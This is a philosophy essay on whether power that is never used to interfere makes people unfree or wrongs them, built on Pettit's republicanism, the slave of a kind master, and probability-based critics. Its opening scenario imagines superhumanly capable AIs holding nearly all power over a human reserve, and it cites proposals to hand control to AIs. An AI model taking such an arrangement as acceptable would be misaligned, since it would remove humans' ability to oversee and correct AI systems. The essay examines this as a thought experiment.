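# Whether unexercised power to interfere wrongs those never interfered with

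## What is it to hold power over someone and never use it?

Unexercised power is an ability to interfere in other people's lives that its holder does not use. A king may leave his subjects alone, and a landlord with a right to evict may never evict anyone. Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers, who take their name from the Roman republic, hold that people subject to such power lose freedom. Their critics hold that any loss depends on how probable interference is, so power that nobody is at all likely to use takes away little or nothing. Philosophers have given less attention to whether anyone wrongs these people merely by having the power.

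Suppose, as an extreme case, that artificial intelligences (AIs) far more capable than people come to hold nearly all power. They leave humans a territory or a share of resources to run for themselves. These humans hold elections, pass laws, raise children and argue about where to build roads. The AIs could override any of their decisions but never do.

Some writers have proposed similar arrangements. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and AIs decide what happens in the rest of the cosmos. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, defend keeping Earth and its vicinity for humans and other Earth life while something else, perhaps an advanced AI, remakes everything beyond for the sake of moral value. They point out that the Sun is one of at least a hundred billion stars in the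 Milky Way, so even a reserve the size of the solar system would take almost nothing from the other side. Bentham's Bulldog also expects a full handoff to include AI control of the legal system, in which case the humans' title to their share would presumably depend on the AIs' willingness to honour it.

By stipulation, the successors can override the humans, know that they can, wish the humans well, and have never interfered. The stipulations don't settle why. The successors may have made a promise, or they may be incapable of wanting to interfere. Or the humans may so far have done nothing the successors mind, in which case the clean record is poor evidence of what would happen if the humans chose something the successors hated. The stipulations also leave open whether there is an external check, which is a restraint from outside the successors that would stop them if they changed their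 minds and does not depend on their goodwill.

### Interference, and the power to interfere

An argument about interference that never happens needs a clear account of what interference would be. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) begins by defining a choice by its options, which are things the chooser can do or not do as they wish. Taking one option rules out the others, and together the options cover every possibility. Two ways of doing something count as one option if the difference between them does not matter. For example, a person who wants to air an opinion in a newspaper can send a letter or an email, but if they do not care which, the two count as one option.

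A person, or a body such as a company or a state, interferes in someone else's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates the first three with a bicycle. Running over someone's bicycle removes the option of riding it. Slashing a tyre replaces that option with riding after a repair. Telling a credulous owner that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents the option.

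Replacement is the least obvious of these, and it covers a great deal because it includes penalties. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, argues that a penalty on some option X replaces it with a different option, X-minus, so long as the chooser minds the penalty. An ordinary offer of a reward leaves X available, because the chooser can refuse the reward, and adds X-plus as another option. A "reward" that nobody could refuse would reduce freedom just as a penalty does, however welcome it was.

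Power over someone, in the sense used here, is the ability to interfere in their choices more or less at will. Pettit's example is a worker whose employer could dismiss her for speaking out for or against the government. At election time, she can support the government in public, criticise it, or keep quiet. The employer could turn "criticise it" into "criticise it and lose your job", but he neither does so nor threatens to. He has not interfered by the definition above, but she says what she likes only because he is willing to let her. Pettit calls the employer's position standby control.

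Under the definition, the employer must know about his power, but the worker need not. Someone who had the means to interfere but did not know it would have what Pettit calls a material power of interference, and would not yet be able to interfere in the full sense. If the worker discovers years later that her old contract let the employer dismiss her for her opinions, she learns what her position had been all along. So in the reserve case, the stipulation that the successors are aware of their power matters, but whether the humans are also aware of it does not.

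Republicans object to a power to interfere only when it is uncontrolled, meaning that the person exposed to it cannot check it. In an example of Pettit's that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them without a day's notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses her at midnight, he blocks something she wants to do, but she controls his power over her because he is acting on her instructions and must answer to her. Older texts call uncontrolled power "arbitrary", which is misleading because a perfectly predictable master may still have it. Pettit defines domination as exposure to another agent's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not the agent uses it. He objects most firmly to such power over what he calls the basic liberties, the choices people need in order to flourish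 in their society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and how to manage their own affairs. The successors' power extends to all of these choices.

### Worse off, less free, aggrieved, wronged

It is easy to slide between four claims about the worker:

1. She is worse off than she would be if her employer lacked the power.
2. She is less free.
3. She has a complaint, meaning a justified grievance that somebody ought to put right.
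4. Somebody wrongs her, by breaching a duty owed to her in particular.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists of domination more often assume that it is unjust than explain why, probably because their standard examples are slavery, tyranny and patriarchy. These are so plainly unjust that all four claims are true of the victims at once, and nobody has to ask which claim supports which. We do have to ask when an employer could dismiss workers but never does.

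A person can be worse off without anyone having wronged them. Two people sit an examination for one post, the examiner marks fairly, and the better candidate gets it. The other has spent months studying and has lost a job they had reasonable hopes of getting, but nobody has wronged them. Mill (1859) used competitive examinations to make this point in *On Liberty*, arguing that society recognises no legal or moral right that would protect disappointed competitors from this sort of loss. The size of the loss does not determine whether the loser was wronged, because they might have lost just as much if the winner had bribed the examiner, and in that case the winner would have wronged them.

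A person can also be made less free without being wronged. A burglar in prison is less free to go where he likes, but he has no complaint about this if his trial and sentence were fair. According to Pettit, it is part of the ordinary idea of freedom that a hindrance reduces freedom even when it is morally appropriate.

It is more contentious whether someone can have a complaint when nobody has wronged them. Pettit argues that they can, because a complaint about domination always has an addressee but need not have an offender. The addressee may be a bystander, typically the state, that can put things right. On this account, the worker can demand a better employment law without accusing her employer of anything. One might reply that a legislature wrongs her if it could easily protect her and does not bother, so there is still an offender, though it is the legislature rather than the employer.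 Either way, the worker's lack of freedom does not by itself show that her employer has wronged her, and anyone who thinks he has must identify the duty he breached.

### Negative and republican freedom

*Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines negative freedom as the absence of obstacles, barriers or constraints. Isaiah Berlin, whose 1958 essay made the term standard, was concerned with the area in which people can act without interference from others. He pictured options as doors. A person is free in a choice only if every door is open, including those they don't want to go through. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison. Defenders of negative freedom disagree about what closes a door. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend "pure negative freedom", count only prevention, but this includes preventing combinations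 of acts. A worker who can speak her mind or keep her job, but not both, is therefore unfree to that extent. On the simplest version of negative freedom, the employer who never interferes leaves every door open, so the worker is free to speak.

Republican freedom is the absence of domination. The Romans contrasted the *liber*, or free person, with the slave, who depended on the will of a *dominus*, or master, and Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner have built a modern theory on that contrast. Pettit adds to Berlin's picture of the doors a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at his own discretion. Republican freedom requires open doors and no such doorkeeper. So a person can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them, like the slave of a kind master. Interference can also occur without domination. A tax law interferes with the people who pay it, but if they share adequately in controlling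 the state that makes the law, the state does not dominate them by collecting the tax. Republican freedom, like negative freedom, comes in degrees.

### What it would mean to "reduce to" probability

Critics of republicanism often argue that non-domination reduces to the probability of interference. On this view, how free a person is depends only on how likely it is, for each action or combination of actions they might try, that somebody would stop or penalise them. Who has power over them matters only in so far as it changes these probabilities. The probabilities are conditional on trying, so they cover acts the person will never attempt. A worker who always keeps quiet may never have been penalised, yet still be less free because she would probably be penalised if she spoke up.

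Suppose Ana's employer can legally dismiss her for criticising the government. He is easy-going, and the chance that he would do it is one in a thousand. Ben's employer has no such right, and a court would reverse the dismissal and fine him. But employers sometimes break the law and courts sometimes fail, so Ben's chance of losing his job for criticising the government is also one in a thousand. If non-domination reduces to the probability of interference, Ana and Ben are equally free in this respect, and anyone who calls Ana less free is either mistaken or talking about something other than freedom. A republican will say they differ, because only Ana's security depends on her employer's good nature.

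Both sides can accept that uncontrolled power usually makes interference more probable. The critics hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their position, that *only* this greater probability can adequately explain the fear and precariousness that republicans describe. Pettit grants that probability is one cause for concern, and that people will worry more as it rises. But he thinks that being under another agent's power is a separate cause for concern, which remains however unlikely the agent is to act.

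Ana and Ben differ in who has power over them, but both still face a real chance of interference. In the reserve, the successors have about as much power over the humans as anyone could have, but if their goodwill is as firm as their record suggests, the probability that they will use it is close to zero. On the probability view, the humans then have very little to object to, though Pettit's separate cause for concern applies in full.

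## Why do republicans call the slave of a kind master unfree?

A slave in ancient Rome might have a kind master who never interferes with him. The slave chooses his own work, keeps what he earns and spends his evenings wherever he likes. But Roman law lets the master beat him, confine him to the house or sell him at any time, and the slave can do nothing about it. Republicans hold that this power makes him unfree, even if the master never uses it. Pettit sees a modern parallel in a wife whose society gives husbands powers that wives lack.

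Few real masters can have been like this one, but the case is useful because it removes nearly everything else that is wrong with slavery, such as violence and forced labour, and leaves the master's power. If the slave is still unfree, his unfreedom must come from that power or, as critics argue, from the chance that the master will one day use it.

### The Roman sources

The Romans who made this point were usually worried about themselves rather than their slaves. In 43 BC, when the Senate was debating whether to make peace with Mark Antony, Cicero told the senator Calenus that such a peace would be slavery (*Philippics* 8.12). Even if a master is not tyrannical, he said, "it is a most miserable thing that he should be able to be so". He then gave a different reason, that royal power is unstable and Calenus, who hoped to share in Antony's, would not always benefit from it. A critic of republicanism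 could accept this second reason, because it concerns what is likely to happen.

In a passage reposted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Skinner draws a general idea of freedom from Roman law and the Roman historians. The *Digest*, a sixth-century compilation of legal writings, divides people into the free and slaves, who are *in potestate*, in the power of a master. Skinner then turns to Sallust, Livy and Tacitus, who thought that anyone who depends on another person's "mere goodwill" lives in servitude, however grand their position. Tacitus said that the whole senatorial class lived in servitude under the emperor Tiberius.

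The legal evidence is more mixed than this suggests. Roman law also put sons and daughters in their father's power, often well into adulthood, and still counted them as free. The *Digest*, in the translation quoted by *Two notions of liberty revisited*, defines freedom as the natural ability to do whatever one wishes unless force or law prevents it, which sounds like non-interference. Medieval commentators noticed that this definition seems to make slaves free as well, since a slave can also do whatever he has permission to do.

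*Keeping Republican Freedom Simple* (Pettit 2002) quotes the seventeenth-century English republican Algernon Sidney, who wrote that a man is a slave even if he serves "the best and gentlest man in the world". A century later, Richard Price denied that people under a master's power are free "however equitably and kindly they may be treated". He said the same of whole communities, so in his view a colony with a mild imperial government was unfree. Republican writers also objected to the king having a veto, whether or not he used it.

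Skinner and Pettit revived the argument in the 1990s. Skinner at first thought these writers wanted freedom from interference and valued political participation because it protected that freedom. Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism* argued that they had a different idea of freedom, and Skinner soon agreed that for them depending on someone's goodwill was enough to make a person unfree. The two still disagree about laws. Pettit reads Skinner as holding that interference and domination each take freedom away, so a fair law that restricts people is as bad in this respect as a kind master who does not. Pettit thinks the master is worse, because domination "compromises" freedom, whereas a fair law only "conditions" it by narrowing the range of choices people can make without being dominated, much as poverty or illness would.

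On Pettit's view, a slave whom nobody has ever stopped from doing anything is less free than a citizen who has just paid a speeding fine, provided that the citizens control the state that fines them. He argues that the republican tradition agreed with him because its writers complained bitterly about kind masters and hardly at all about fair laws. This is good evidence of what they believed, but they may have been wrong.

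### Pettit's definition

In *Republicanism*, Pettit set three conditions, and one agent dominates another to the extent that it meets them:

1. It is able to interfere with the other agent.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. The interference would affect some of the choices open to the other agent.

Domination may be limited to particular choices. An employer may dominate his workers in what they say about politics but not in whom they marry. Domination also applies only to choices the person could otherwise make. Pettit holds that someone who is incapable of taking an option is not a candidate for freedom in that choice. For example, if a slave can't swim, his master doesn't make him unfree to swim the Tiber.

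The word "arbitrary" caused trouble. In 2002 Pettit explained that a power of interference is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to track the interests that the other person avows or would readily avow. The kind master does track the slave's interests, asking what the slave wants and taking the answer seriously. But nothing forces him to, so his power is arbitrary even when he means well and doesn't use it.

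Some readers took "arbitrary" to mean "unjustified". Pettit thinks they confused an arbitrary power of interference, which is an unchecked power, with a power of arbitrary interference, which sounds like a power to do something wrong. If "arbitrary" did mean "unjustified", we would have to decide whether a master was entitled to his power before we could say whether his slave was free. A defender of slavery could then accept the republican definition and still conclude that slaves are free. Republicans could not argue that slavery is unjust because it makes people unfree, since they would already have assumed that it is unjust to show that slaves are unfree.

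Dzoba writes in *Guarding Against Imperium* that Pettit introduced counter-control in work from 2008 and 2012 to answer liberal critics and to explain, without moral terms, how interference could occur without domination. The question became whether the person exposed to a power controls it, and "uncontrolled" replaced "arbitrary".

The change from "arbitrary" to "uncontrolled" power was substantive. Suppose a guardian manages a woman's money, and a strict inspector makes sure that he always serves her avowed interests. She cannot instruct or dismiss either of them. On the 2002 wording, the guardian's power is not arbitrary, because the inspector forces him to track her interests. But it is uncontrolled, because she has no check on it herself. The kind master's power over his slave is both arbitrary and uncontrolled, since no inspector constrains him and the slave has no say.

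### The prisoner and the flatterer

A definition of domination does not show that freedom is the absence of domination. Pettit's best-known argument that it is begins with Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. As Pettit reads him, Hobbes holds that a hindrance, such as a locked door or a river, takes away freedom only if it prevents a person from doing what he wants to do. Berlin counts only hindrances that other people impose, but he counts them even when they block something the person does not want to do.

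Berlin objected that, on one view of freedom, a prisoner could become free just by learning to love his cell. Pettit calls this objection devastating, and remarks that Berlin seems not to have realised that Hobbes held that view. The objection serves as a test, which a theory of freedom fails if it lets people free themselves merely by adapting their desires to their circumstances. Berlin's own theory passes because the cell is locked whatever the prisoner wants.

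In a 2011 article on Berlin, Pettit argued that Berlin's theory fails a very similar test. Suppose the slave is deciding whether to visit his brother in another town, and the master means to forbid it. The slave praises the master's poetry and laughs at his jokes until the master is happy for him to go or stay as he pleases. Both options are now open, so on Berlin's view the slave is free in this choice. But he would have become free by flattering his owner, which Pettit finds as absurd as the prisoner's self-liberation. Pettit holds that a theory of freedom must not let people free themselves merely by ingratiating themselves with whoever has power over them. Republican freedom passes this test, because the master can still forbid the visit.

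Pettit writes that if you are free to speak your mind, you can speak or keep quiet regardless of what you or anyone else would prefer you to do. Although the two tests, your own preferences and other people's, seem to belong together, someone who accepts the point about adaptation may not have to accept the point about ingratiation.

Berlin can consistently hold that a slave gains freedom by flattering his master, even though a prisoner doesn't gain it by changing what he wants. Berlin refused to call the prisoner free because one of his options was closed, and it stays closed whatever he wants. The slave could not have visited his brother yesterday, but now that he has charmed his master, he can either visit or stay away. On this view, freedom depends on which options are open, so other people's wishes matter because they can open or close options, while one's own wishes don't.

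The ingratiation test also needs tightening, because people sometimes do free themselves by pleasing the powerful. A Roman slave could become free by charming his master into releasing him, and nobody finds that absurd. A master who frees his slave gives up his power, whereas the one who merely allows a visit keeps it. So the test should be that people cannot become free by pleasing someone who can still stop them. That is plausible, but it is hardly distinct from the claim that the slave of a kind master is unfree, which the argument was meant to establish.

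The argument does show that anyone who keeps Berlin's view must accept that a man can become freer by grovelling while remaining a slave. (Carter and Kramer reply that he gains less than it seems, since he still can't visit his brother without grovelling.) Some people will find this unacceptable, and they have reason to look for another theory. Others will say that the slave really is freer than he was yesterday, and that what remains wrong with his situation is something other than a lack of freedom.

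By 2024 Pettit himself claimed less, granting that Hobbes, Berlin and the republicans all respect enough of our ordinary assumptions about freedom to have a theory of freedom rather than of something else. The remaining question is which sort of freedom is important enough to guide the design of institutions. He argues that freedom from interference is not important enough if a doorkeeper can withdraw it. He also suggests that Berlin might have found the republican idea appealing, because Berlin once wrote that a free person needs room in which to be "legally accountable to no one".

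This states the dispute more fairly but makes it harder to win. Pettit prefers republican freedom partly because it is more demanding, but one can always invent a more demanding ideal. His better argument is that a theory of the just state built on non-domination would fit our considered judgements about justice as a whole. But the judgement about the slave is then only one of many. Someone who does not share it might accept the theory for other reasons, or might find that a rival theory fits the other judgements just as well.

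### A master who watches and a master who doesn't

Pettit has a more direct reply to the claim that the slave's doors are all open. Pettit says that people in the slave's position can choose as they wish only if they have permission. So the slave's options are to visit his brother if the master allows it and to stay at home if the master allows it, not simply to visit or stay. On this view, the master is in control even while he looks on and approves.

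The claim that the slave is unfree is convincing when the master has limits in mind. Suppose he likes the slave's friends but would step in if the slave took up with gladiators. The slave has no interest in gladiators, so the master never interferes, but the slave still keeps only company his master accepts. Pettit counts this as active control because the master would hinder one of the options if the slave chose it. Berlin can also call the slave unfree here, for the same reason.

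Now suppose the master watches the slave and would let him do anything. The master would hinder him only after a change of mind, but because he is watching, he could then act at once. He is like a driving instructor who has his own brake pedal and is content to let the pupil drive. It is natural enough to say that the instructor is in charge of the car, and Pettit's talk of standby control is most persuasive in cases like this.

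A master who has moved to a villa in Spain no longer watches the slave. He does not know what the slave is doing and would not care if he did, so it is odd to say that he controls whom the slave has dinner with. He isn't letting the slave choose, in the way that a driving instructor lets a pupil drive, because he has never considered the question. He is more like an instructor who has got out of the car.

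On Pettit's view, the master in Spain still dominates the slave. Under Pettit's definition of standby control, it is enough that the master could hinder the slave if he wanted to, and the definition does not mention watching. This can be true even of a master who wishes he did not have the power. The master in Spain can always interfere by letter, but somebody would first have to tell him what was going on, and the letter would take weeks. Because he can interfere less easily, he dominates the slave to a lesser degree.

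But if this is all that control means, then saying that the master controls the slave just repeats that he could interfere. The appeal to control explains why unexercised power takes away freedom only where there is some supervision. In the case of the master in Spain, the republican has to claim that power is enough by itself.

Republicans also can't explain why the slave is unfree by saying that needing permission changes the slave's options. Pettit counts replacing someone's options as interference. If needing permission replaced every option with a different one, the kind master would be interfering constantly, and the case would no longer be one of domination without interference.

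It is also unclear whether "visit my brother" and "visit my brother if the master allows it" are different options. For Pettit, a difference between two options counts only if it matters to the chooser or is conventionally taken to matter. Suppose the slave no longer minds needing permission. If only his own attitude counted, the two options would now be the same, and he would have recovered his freedom by ceasing to care, just as the prisoner did. To avoid this, Pettit has to rely on convention. That may be enough, since most people do mind living by someone else's permission. But a critic can then ask whether they mind anything more than the risk that the permission will end.

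Forgetting is different from not caring, because Pettit holds that dominators must know about their power. If the master in Spain forgot that he owned the slave, he would stop dominating him until his steward reminded him, though the slave might notice no difference. Pettit accepts the principle behind this result. He says that where such a power is likely to come to light, domination is likely to follow but has not happened yet. So the slave can complain only that domination is probable, at least as far as this master is concerned.

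### Looking people in the eye

Nobody is safe from every kind of interference. Friends can sulk and colleagues can make a meeting unpleasant. Republicans therefore have to say which powers matter and how much protection against them is enough. Pettit rejects doing this by adding up each person's undominated choices, because the total would differ from person to person, while the tradition treats being a free person as a status that everyone can hold equally.

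Pettit relies instead on what he calls the eyeball test. People have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without anybody's power to interfere with them giving them good reason for fear or deference. The test concerns reasons rather than feelings because, as Pettit points out, a timid person may fear someone who has no power over them, and a defiant slave may fear nobody despite having good reason to. He also excludes deference that has some other source, so fawning on a novelist to win their friendship does not make someone unfree.

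The protection has to cover the basic liberties, which vary by place and time. Pettit requires that everyone be able to exercise them at once, so driving on whichever side of the road one likes can't be a basic liberty, though traveling under the rules of the road can. Power over other choices may still be bad to some extent, but power over the basic liberties is clearly objectionable and amounts to domination of the person rather than of a single choice. The kind master dominates the slave in this way because he has power over all of the slave's basic liberties.

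The protection does not have to be absolute. It may leave people open to trivial penalties, according to Pettit, and it need not always come from the law. Sometimes social norms, or the prospect of being shunned, are clearly enough to keep the rich from using some power they have over the poor.

In any realistic case, the slave of a kind master fails the eyeball test. He has good reason to study his master's moods and keep some opinions to himself, because his master's kindness could end even after years. (The philosopher Niko Kolodny would say that the problem with such deference is inferiority, not unfreedom.) But suppose that the master's kindness is unshakeable and does not depend on how the slave behaves. A good reason to fear someone is usually that they might do harm, and this master will not. Nor does the slave need to defer to him, since he would gain nothing by it. It seems that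 the slave can look his master in the eye, and that by this test he has all the protection he needs.

Pettit could reply that the master's power is itself a good reason for fear or deference, however certain the slave is that the master will never use it. But this is hard to reconcile with what he says about social norms. The poor can look the rich in the eye because the rich, who still have the means to interfere, reliably hold back for fear of being shunned. If reliable restraint is enough when it comes from fear of being shunned, republicans need to explain why it is not enough when it comes from kindness. They can say that norms are an external check, since other people do the shunning, and that a master's kindness is not. That difference is real, but it concerns where the slave's safety comes from, and he may have no more to fear when kindness protects him than when norms do.

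## Can the slave's unfreedom be explained by probable interference?

If a master's kindness can protect a slave from interference as well as a good law would, republicans may have confused being free with having one's freedom protected. William Paley, an English clergyman and philosopher, made this charge in 1785 in *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy*. Some writers defined liberty as living only under laws to which one has consented. Paley thought they were describing "the safeguards and preservatives of liberty" rather than liberty itself. In his view, consent matters because it makes pointless restrictions less probable. On that view, someone who lacks this safeguard but is never restricted has not lost any liberty.

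Paley accepted this implication, writing that if a despot's edicts were as likely to serve the people as an assembly's votes, the despot's government would be no less free than the purest democracy. Price called even a mildly governed colony unfree, but Paley's answer would have depended on how long the mild government was likely to last.

Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson built a theory of freedom on this question in *Freedom from Fear* (2007). People who want to be free could guard against interference that actually occurs, interference that could possibly occur, or interference that will probably occur. To choose between these strategies, Goodin and Jackson imagine that they want to paint their house white and a city ordinance prohibits it, in a passage that Goldwater (2020) quotes in *Freedom and Actual Interference*. If only actual interference counted, they would be free to paint until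 the constable knocked with his handcuffs, but the ordinance affected their freedom long before that. If merely possible interference counted, they would be unfree whenever there was any chance of a constable, however remote, and they think it premature to take fright at that. So they settle on the third strategy and define freedom as "the absence of any probable external impediments to action". (The second strategy also has no obvious stopping point, since almost anything is possible, and some critics conclude that it makes freedom impossible.)

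The example conflates the question of when the owners are unfree with the question of when they should be afraid. These can have different answers, since someone serving life in prison has little left to fear from the police but hardly any freedom. On the theory, the owners' freedom depends on how likely it is that somebody would stop or punish them if they started painting, not on whether they should be afraid. This is very likely in a city that fines everyone who tries, even if nobody has tried for years, but very unlikely in a city that forgot about the ordinance decades ago. In the second city, the owners are about as free to paint their house white as to paint it green.

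Most real slaves are plainly unfree on this view, because their masters interfere with them constantly or would do so at the first sign of disobedience. A slave who has won his master over is harder to account for. Interference with him may now be improbable, but only because he spends his days keeping the master happy. To explain what he has lost, the critics need more than a separate probability of interference for each thing he might do.

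### Counting combinations of acts

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer begin with a very narrow definition of unfreedom. As Carter (2007) explains in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, people are unfree to do something only if someone else has made it impossible for them. If a man builds a three-metre wall around his garden that his neighbour can't climb, the neighbour is unfree to enter. If the wall is two metres high and the neighbour could get over it with a huge effort, he is free to enter. He is also free to enter through an open door in the wall, even if the owner credibly threatens to kill him for doing so.

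Carter says this because he thinks, following Hillel Steiner, that threats and offers work in the same way. A driver has some reason not to park in a certain space if the city will fine her $10. She has a much stronger reason if someone offers her $10,000 to park elsewhere. If the fine took away her freedom to park there, the offer would too, and people who think of freedom as the absence of obstacles don't usually want to say that. Pettit would not accept the comparison, because he treats penalties and refusable rewards differently.

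Masters rule largely by threats, which makes slavery seem hard to explain with this definition. If the master threatens to lock the slave up for visiting his brother, the slave is still free to visit him. Carter and Kramer answer that a person's overall freedom depends on which acts he can perform together or in sequence. The slave can visit his brother today or go to the market tomorrow, but he can't do both if the master would lock him up tonight for the visit, so he has less overall freedom.

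*The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”* (Carter and Shnayderman 2018) takes up Joel Feinberg's comparison of a person's liberties to railway lines. At each junction, one track may lead onto a main line with many further branches and another into a siding. When a master threatens a slave, the slave can still take either track, but the threat has turned one of them into a siding.

A simplified example shows roughly how much a master can take away by such threats. Suppose that each day for a week the slave can either run an errand for his master or visit his brother, but the first time he skips the errand, the master will lock him up for the rest of the week. A free man with the same two options each day could spend the week in 128 different ways. The slave could spend it in only eight, because he can either obey every day or disobey for the first time on one of the seven days.

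Masters are not perfectly predictable, so Carter and Kramer weight each combination by the probability that nobody would prevent it if the person tried. If the master locks the slave up only half the time the slave disobeys, the slave has on average about 33 different weeks open to him. Carter and Kramer's own measures are more elaborate than this, but they also use combinations and their probabilities.

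The critics can also use this count to answer the charge that, on their view, a slave could free himself by flattery. In *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, Moen (2023) discusses Kramer's example of a bully, Barry, who stops Ernest from eating an apple. Ernest curries favour with Barry for a while, and Barry then lets him eat it. According to Moen, Ernest has not gained a new freedom, because he was free all along to eat the apple later if he grovelled first, and he was never free to eat it without grovelling.

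The slave who praises his master's poetry before visiting his brother is in the same position. He can flatter and visit, flatter and stay at home, or do neither. Unlike a free man, he can't visit without flattering, and flattery won't give him that option. If he can't be sure that flattery will work, the visit becomes more probable once the master smiles. But the calculation already included the chances of a smile and of a foul mood, so on average he gains nothing.

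This is a good answer to Pettit's example. It explains what is demeaning about the slave's position by what he can't do, without having to treat his success with the master as a liberation. But it works because the master demands something in return for his permission. If a master asks for no flattery and would let the slave do anything, he has not closed off any combination of acts, and the critics can appeal only to the chance that he will change.

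That chance is larger than the example suggests. As Carter and Shnayderman point out, the slave depends on his master happening to be kind and not being replaced by someone less accommodating. A Roman slave could suddenly pass to an heir or a creditor. A legally free man did not face that risk, so other things being equal the slave was more likely to suffer interference, however kind his present master was. The critics think this explains why the slave's life was precarious and why he was afraid. In their view, we should object to domination because of its effects on freedom, and we need not define freedom as the absence of domination.

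Those who explain the slave's unfreedom by probable interference can also agree with republicans about what to do. Kramer argues that the best way to make people less likely to exercise oppressive power is usually to stop them from accumulating it. This is Paley's view of safeguards, but it supports abolishing slavery rather than encouraging masters to be kind.

Carter and Shnayderman report the liberal reply to the case of a slave who really is safe, both from his master and from everybody who might replace the master. The reply is that this case is highly unrealistic, and that if it were realistic, there would be no reason to describe the slave's life as one of precariousness and fear, and so no reason to call him unfree. The last step is too quick, because it follows only if precariousness and fear were the reasons for calling him unfree, and republicans say that the master's power was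 reason enough.

### Do the two theories disagree in practice?

Carter and Kramer conclude that republicans did not need a new definition of freedom. In *How Are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) calls their claim the equivalent-judgements thesis, which holds that a particular negative definition of freedom and one influential republican definition imply comparative judgements that are equivalent "to all intents and purposes". People who hold these different definitions will therefore largely agree about who is freer than whom, whether someone has lost freedom, and how much freedom different groups in a society have.

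The thesis leaves open whether the two definitions are equivalent and whether the negative one is better. Carter grants that his earlier work failed to make this clear. The rankings might agree because domination is simply probable prevention. Or they might agree because the two are distinct but usually occur together, much as the tallest trees in a wood may also tend to be the oldest. In that case, republicans could be right about what freedom is, and the negative theory would still be a reliable guide to who has it.

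So a single strange case can't refute the thesis, but a realistic range of cases in which the two theories rank people differently would. A policy that would make people freer according to one theory and less free according to the other would also refute it.

Ana and Ben ran the same small risk of dismissal for criticising the government, although only Ana's employer had a legal right to dismiss her. If Ana's employer mellows and her risk halves, she becomes freer than Ben on the probability view but remains less free than him on the republican view. Such cases need not be rare. In one country, the law may protect workers like Ben, but employers often ignore it and the courts take years. In another, there may be no such law, but employers are so short of staff that they tolerate almost any opinion.

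A republican can reply that a law employers often ignore isn't much of a check, so Ben is exposed to his employer's power too. That seems right, but it helps Carter, because the more republicans judge a protection by how well it works, the closer their ranking comes to one based on probability. To keep the two rankings distinct, they have to count Ben's legal protection in his favour apart from any effect it has on his employer's behaviour.

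Moen (2020) examined the thesis at length in *The Republican Dilemma* and found that it holds for Pettit's conception of freedom. Moen's later article gives the main steps of the argument. To pass Pettit's eyeball test, people need rights that the state reliably enforces, and these rights also increase pure negative freedom. A law that protects freedom of movement does restrict people, because anyone who blocks someone else's path risks a penalty and so can no longer both block it and do whatever the penalty would prevent. But the law makes far more combinations of acts possible than it rules out, because each person can move about without others getting in the way. In Moen's view, the institutions that Pettit recommends are practically indistinguishable from those a defender of pure negative freedom would choose.

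Moen does find a way for republicans to recommend different policies from those of the pure negative theory. Protecting people from one another always involves interfering with them, so a theory of freedom that requires more protection must treat more interference as harmless. Pettit asks citizens only to be ready to protest if they notice officials abusing their power. A stronger republicanism could call for citizens to look for abuses, and for social pressure to make sure they do. This might protect people better against uncontrolled power, but take away so many other ways of spending their time that their pure negative freedom would fall.

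Promoting the stronger kind of freedom is hard to accept for a republican like Pettit, who wants the state to be neutral between different ideas of how to live. Some people would rather look after their families or pray than keep watch on officials, and the state would have to change their preferences. The dilemma in Moen's title is that republicans can either respect the variety of modern life, and in doing so promote pure negative freedom, or have a distinctive ideal that doesn't suit modern societies. Moen thinks such an ideal could still be useful as a standard for criticising citizens who take no interest in politics.

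Moen's argument supports the claim about policy more than the claim about individuals. The same institutions can serve two aims that rank people differently. A town might install street lights to reduce crime or to make residents feel safe, but the residents who feel safest need not be the ones who face the least crime. Even for policy, showing that enforceable rights promote both kinds of freedom doesn't show that the two sides would always spend a limited budget in the same way. One might give priority to people whose bosses hold unchecked power and the other to people whose bosses are most likely to use it.

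Harbour (2012), in *Non-domination and pure negative liberty*, thinks that neither side has explained what people lose when others dominate them. Against Pettit's reply to Carter and Kramer, he argues that Pettit must either concede that domination does not limit the freedom of someone who regards it as consistent with her own best interests, or accept that a person can be forced to be free, which Pettit explicitly wants to avoid. For example, a wife might sincerely believe that her husband's legal power over her is good for her. She is free if her opinion settles the matter, but otherwise a court could presumably make her free by abolishing the power against her will.

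The second result is not obviously so terrible. A court that emancipated a contented slave against his wishes would still have freed him. People usually find the idea of forcing someone to be free sinister because it suggests that the force is itself a kind of freedom, but nobody has to say that about the court. Pettit's later emphasis on control also makes it easier for him to deny that the wife is free, since approving of her husband's power gives her no check on it.

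Harbour nonetheless agrees with Pettit that domination and negative liberty are sometimes compatible. If so, Carter and Kramer have not accounted for every case of domination, whatever the weaknesses of Pettit's own theory.

### Slavery as a prison wall

Everyone so far has accepted that a slave might escape actual interference if he happened to have the right master. Goldwater thinks this is a mistake. On his view, a slave can't have a non-interfering master any more than a prisoner can have a non-interfering cell.

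A prison wall interferes with a prisoner for his whole sentence, even while he sits quietly on his bed. If it interfered only when he pushed against it, he could free himself by keeping still. Goldwater says that an absurd result like this refutes the extra assumption that interference happens only at moments of struggle, not the theory that freedom is non-interference. Carter and Kramer made the same assumption when they treated interference that *would* happen as merely possible. But the prisoner would fail to get out because of a solid wall that already exists. Just as glass is actually fragile even while nobody is breaking it, the wall actually interferes with choices the prisoner never makes.

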